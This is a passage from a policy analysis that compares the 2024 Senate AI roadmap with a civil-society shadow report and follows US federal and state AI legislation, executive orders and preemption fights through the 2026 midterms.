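The groups demanded enforceable law but drafted no statutory language for any of the eleven areas and named no pending bill for Congress to pass. The essays on consumers and democracy propose the least law. The consumer essay covers false statements about real people, leaks of personal data, bad medical advice and sexual deepfakes. It criticises Snapchat for warning that its AI feature may be harmful and leaving users to check what it tells them. The essay concludes that "this is not enough" but proposes no rule.

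The democracy essay describes how companies use trade secrets, forced arbitration and contractor defenses to avoid public scrutiny. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab gave Hendrix an example from her work. Men in prison had noticed that one vaguely worded question seemed to determine whether a risk-scoring tool recommended them for release. They asked for the manual explaining how counselors should answer it, but the prison refused because the manual was a trade secret. Conti-Cook eventually obtained it. A law could stop agencies from withholding such documents, but the groups did not ask for one.

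On these two subjects the senators were often more specific, though they mostly asked committees to consider ideas. They raised liability for harm to consumers, reasonable steps to protect children online, and labels for AI-generated election material.

Model bills already existed. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had written an Online Civil Rights Act that would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, require testing before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, had written the Responsible Advanced AI Act. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, pointed to that bill in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), where he complained that a year of listening sessions had yielded no draft legislation. *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* was written in only a few days, which explains why it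 includes no draft bills but not why it endorses no existing ones.

### Do they agree about public money?

Hendrix suggested to the authors that they were closer to the senators on industrial policy, the use of public spending and support to steer an industry's development. He thought their language on the CHIPS Act and the NAIRR was close to the Senate's, although they wanted a clearer mandate for the money. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change said there was "a lot more alignment there". He objected to what the senators had left out, and he saw no need to choose between innovation and racial justice.

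Sarah Myers West of AI Now was less conciliatory and doubted that public investment would democratize an industry that a few companies already dominated. She wanted governments to ask first whether AI was the right tool for a task. In her view, AI mainly served to watch people and automate "austerity politics", neither of which was worth billions of public dollars. She gave no figures in the interview to support this sweeping description of how people use AI.

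The shadow report is closer to Eledroos's answer. The groups wanted Congress to fund tools for holding AI companies to account, look beyond large generative models, and judge research proposals by their social and climate effects. They did not ask it to stop spending. Some of their requests fit the roadmap, since the senators wanted to fund research on transparency and privacy, and AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

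West's stronger point was that if the government rented the NAIRR's computing from the largest cloud companies, a programme meant to widen access would also add to those companies' revenue. The senators attached no condition to prevent this. They also did not divide the $32 billion among their priorities, and thezvi, who liked much of the spending plan, thought most of the money could plausibly go to semiconductors.

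### Advanced AI

The largest gap in the other direction concerns future and more capable systems. The senators asked committees to consider a capabilities-based risk regime, meaning rules that depend on what an AI system can do rather than where it is used. They had heard proposals to regulate by computing power, model size or use, but preferred capabilities, with substitute measures where tests were not yet good enough. They also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers. Other recommendations dealt with biological weapons and with AI powerful enough to be classified.

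The report has no section on catastrophic risk, and the subject barely appears outside its consumer reading list, which includes "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The groups used the word "existential" to describe climate change.

Shah told Hendrix that the debate had been stuck on whether AI would "turn into the Terminator", and preferred questions that Congress could hold hearings on and answer now. This is a sensible reason to act on present harms first, but a weaker explanation of what had gone wrong in the Senate. By thezvi's count, existential risk was a topic for at most part of the last two forums, while the more ordinary harms of AI got three full forums.

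People worried about advanced AI were not satisfied with the roadmap either. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed its recognition of the risks from AGI but wanted regulation much sooner. A month later, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), from his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, proposed that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems prove the systems' safety, security and "net public benefit" before release. Independent auditors could block a system, and developers would need a licence. The requirement for proof before release is very close to the shadow report's rule on the burden of proof, although the institute had different dangers in mind.

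There is a good case for regulating both specific uses of AI and powerful general-purpose models. Rules aimed only at powerful systems would miss a simple program that wrongly cuts someone's home care. A general-purpose model may be used in schools, hospitals and armies without being designed for any of them, and the Future of Life Institute argued that rules written use by use would not be enough to control it. The senators' roadmap included a weak version of each approach, while the shadow report had stronger rules for specific uses but nothing on powerful general-purpose models.

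## What became of the roadmap and the report's demands, 2024 to 2026

Congress passed none of the roadmap's main proposals in 2024. None of the three election bills that the Senate Rules Committee approved in May became law before the November election, although Axios reported that legislators considered the subject particularly urgent. Republicans won the White House and the Senate in that election and kept the House, so from January 2025 Schumer's party could no longer set the agenda in either chamber.

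### Why the 2024 bills failed

In December Schumer told the Senate that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. He said that after the election, Senate Republicans chose to abandon more than a year of work. He did not blame Johnson, and said the two were still talking.

The Republican explanation came mainly from Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, who told colleagues that bills like the Future of AI Innovation Act extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. That bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a basis in law. During a markup, Cruz had proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar.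 No other senator supported his amendment. The sponsors had hoped to attach their bills to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defense act, but Axios reported that Cruz and a few other Republicans kept them out.

Schumer's account is therefore too broad. The bill that Cruz opposed had a Republican co-sponsor in Todd Young, one of the four senators behind the roadmap. Young said nobody had raised a substantive objection to it, and he offered to rename it if that would help. Cruz had also made his view plain in committee, so the election alone does not explain the dispute. The election did reduce the Republicans' incentive to compromise, since they could wait a few weeks and write the bills themselves.

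The Commerce Committee, which Democrats still ran, had also lost time by rescheduling its markup several times. In May Kak and Myers West had warned, correctly, that "the window to see anything into legislation is swiftly closing". The senators published their roadmap more than sixteen months into a twenty-four-month Congress. An earlier start would have given the sponsors a chance to pass their bills before the final weeks, when a few opponents could most easily block them. It would not have removed Cruz's objections, so the delay explains only part of the failure.

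John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, sponsored a bill on auditing AI systems that cleared the Commerce Committee and then stalled. His office promised to reintroduce it. A bipartisan House task force was about to publish its own long report on AI policy. The report would include a section on civil rights, but a source told Axios that it named no bills.

### The roadmap's other requests

Because no law established the AI Safety Institute, it depended on whoever ran the executive branch. The Trump administration has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects Democrats to ask how the institute's mission has changed and whether it has lost staff and independence.

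The CREATE AI Act, which the four senators had asked Congress to pass, also failed to become law in 2024. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource that January without waiting for the bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House task force, reintroduced the bill in 2025.

Congress did not come close to the spending goal. The commission's schedule called for $32 billion for non-defense AI in fiscal year 2026, more than three times the approximately $9 billion that the National Science Foundation received for research in every field in 2024. Congress has not increased science budgets by anything close to that much. But the Trump administration shared the senators' interest in research. Its budget priorities for fiscal year 2027, as the lobbying firm BGR Group described them, favoured new kinds of AI models, more efficient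 computing, and work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control.

Defense measures were easier to pass because Congress passes a defense authorization act every year and members can add smaller measures to it. The act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which the senators behind the roadmap had wanted committees to study. The next defense act was still on the agenda for the weeks after the 2026 election, along with an 11 December deadline for funding the government, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026).

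Congress has still not passed a comprehensive federal privacy law, although the roadmap and the shadow report both called for one. By late 2026 Republicans were planning to override state laws on both privacy and AI. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the midterm results had upset those plans and that the patchwork of state rules would survive.

Intimate deepfakes were the main exception. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz had sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously in 2024, but the House did not take it up that year. The Senate later passed it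 again, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

The clearest new federal protection for consumers therefore came on a subject where the shadow report's groups had proposed no law.

### A different agenda in Washington

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 23 January 2025, in his first week in office. It reversed several of Biden's directives and called for a new plan, which the White House published that July. The 28-page plan listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies. One was to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI rules.

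Some of the new policies went against the shadow report. The groups had wanted to limit the growth of large-scale AI because of its energy use, but Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers. The Environmental Protection Agency then issued guidance that let builders start some work, such as laying cement pads, before they had an air permit. The groups had also asked for action against biased systems to advance racial justice. In his order on "woke" AI, Trump treated efforts to promote diversity as the source of bias and told agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

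In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept one safeguard. BGR Group reported that agencies still had to apply minimum risk practices to "high impact" AI and stop any use that fell short. This requirement is closer to the shadow report's idea of conditions on use than anything Congress has passed, but it covers only federal agencies and a later administration can withdraw it.

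In September 2025, Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. When the roadmap came out in 2024, senators had disagreed about which duties to create, but in 2025 many Republicans in Congress wanted to remove duties that states had already imposed.

### The fight over state laws

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 tax and spending bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. All four members of the AI Working Group voted for the amendment.

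Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that supporters of preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same subject) were circulating new language they hoped to add to the defense act. The act passed in December without it. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and it cut off part of the federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

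The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the shadow report's contributors, opposed each of these moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers a year of responses from EPIC's director, Alan Butler. Butler wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC said offered little protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the commission lacked that power.

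Butler is right that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The federal government must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a valid federal rule. But a lawsuit or the loss of a grant can put pressure on a state without any ruling. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025.

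The technology industry argued for a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described Matt Schruers, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as leading the industry's side after defeats in the Senate and Connecticut. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, accepted that Congress would have to settle the matter, and argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state law would take a deal between the parties.

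Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered one in June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft set federal rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The rules included incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent organisations to verify developers' work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call also quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

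In July the two turned the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two co-sponsors from each party. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and agencies that use AI, protect children and set conditions on their own purchases. Most of the shadow report's demands concerned how employers, police and benefits offices use AI, so the bill would leave states considerable room to adopt them. The main doubt, raised by Broadband Breakfast, is that courts might read "developer" broadly.

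The FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $10 million per violation per day. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the restriction. The shadow report's groups had instead wanted companies to bear the burden of proof before release. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

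### What the states have required

Three states now have laws aimed at large frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| Law | In effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
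| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly concern AI accountability, one of the shadow report's eleven areas, and they meet its demands there only in part. A developer must explain how it manages risk, but it does not have to show that its system is beneficial before releasing it. Illinois relies on outside auditors, whom the groups had not trusted to judge companies harshly. Whistleblower protection covers people who work for AI developers, but not drivers or warehouse workers whose employers use AI. Illinois addressed that problem in a separate law, which since January 2026 has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

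The three frontier laws do not address most of the groups' other demands. They do not limit data collection, separate cloud companies from AI developers, suspend AI in immigration enforcement, guarantee benefit claimants an alternative to software or require annual environmental reports. Voters went further than legislators on energy. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, reports that they passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November 2026.

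It is hard to credit the shadow report with any of these laws. The frontier laws deal mostly with catastrophic risk, which the groups had barely discussed. Colorado's original law was much closer to their demands, but Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, three days before the report came out. EPIC's campaign against preemption continued the coalition's wider work, but EPIC had litigated and lobbied on privacy for decades and would probably have fought preemption anyway. The report's clearest effect was to unite its contributors and signatories behind a common agenda.

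### The midterms and the next Senate leader

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. WilmerHale counted 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats for them, with some races undecided. Hickok and Rotenberg cited exit polls in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Both claims can be true, since a voter can care a great deal about AI and still choose a party for other reasons.

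Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate. There was already some Republican interest. In September Josh Hawley, who had stayed away from Schumer's first forum, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

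The president is a larger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which by WilmerHale's count would require at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. The morning after the election, Hashim speculated that Trump might sign a strong bill because the defeat would make him question his advisers and AI companies were softening their opposition. But Trump had spent the previous year trying to weaken state regulation.

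Democrats have also become less willing to trade away state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argued that her party could not wait for the 2028 presidential election. A federal floor would remove much of EPIC's reason to oppose a national law, but someone would have to decide which state rules were more protective. That could be difficult when, for example, one state requires faster incident reports and another stricter audits.

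The election also reopened the argument about Schumer's methods. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging him for majority leader. On 19 November Hickenlooper wrote to both men that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan ready on the first day, including support for outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

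Van Hollen replied with his own plan. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), it would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, make developers liable for the risks they create and set up a joint committee of both chambers. He also wanted the Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The shadow report's groups had made a very similar demand in 2024. Their proposals on data minimization and workers' rights are less prominent in these plans, which focus on powerful AI models and the companies that build them.

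Hickok and Rotenberg lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another of the shadow report's contributors. On 30 November they wrote that Schumer had made a "consequential mistake" by doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors, and urged the next leader not to repeat it. They had raised the same objection with him in June 2023, before the first forum met, in a letter with the youth group Encode Justice. It now bears on a contest in which Schumer needs his colleagues' votes. A select or joint committee could hold public hearings and draft bills in the open, but neither Hickenlooper's letter nor the reported outline of Van Hollen's plan includes a promise to do so.
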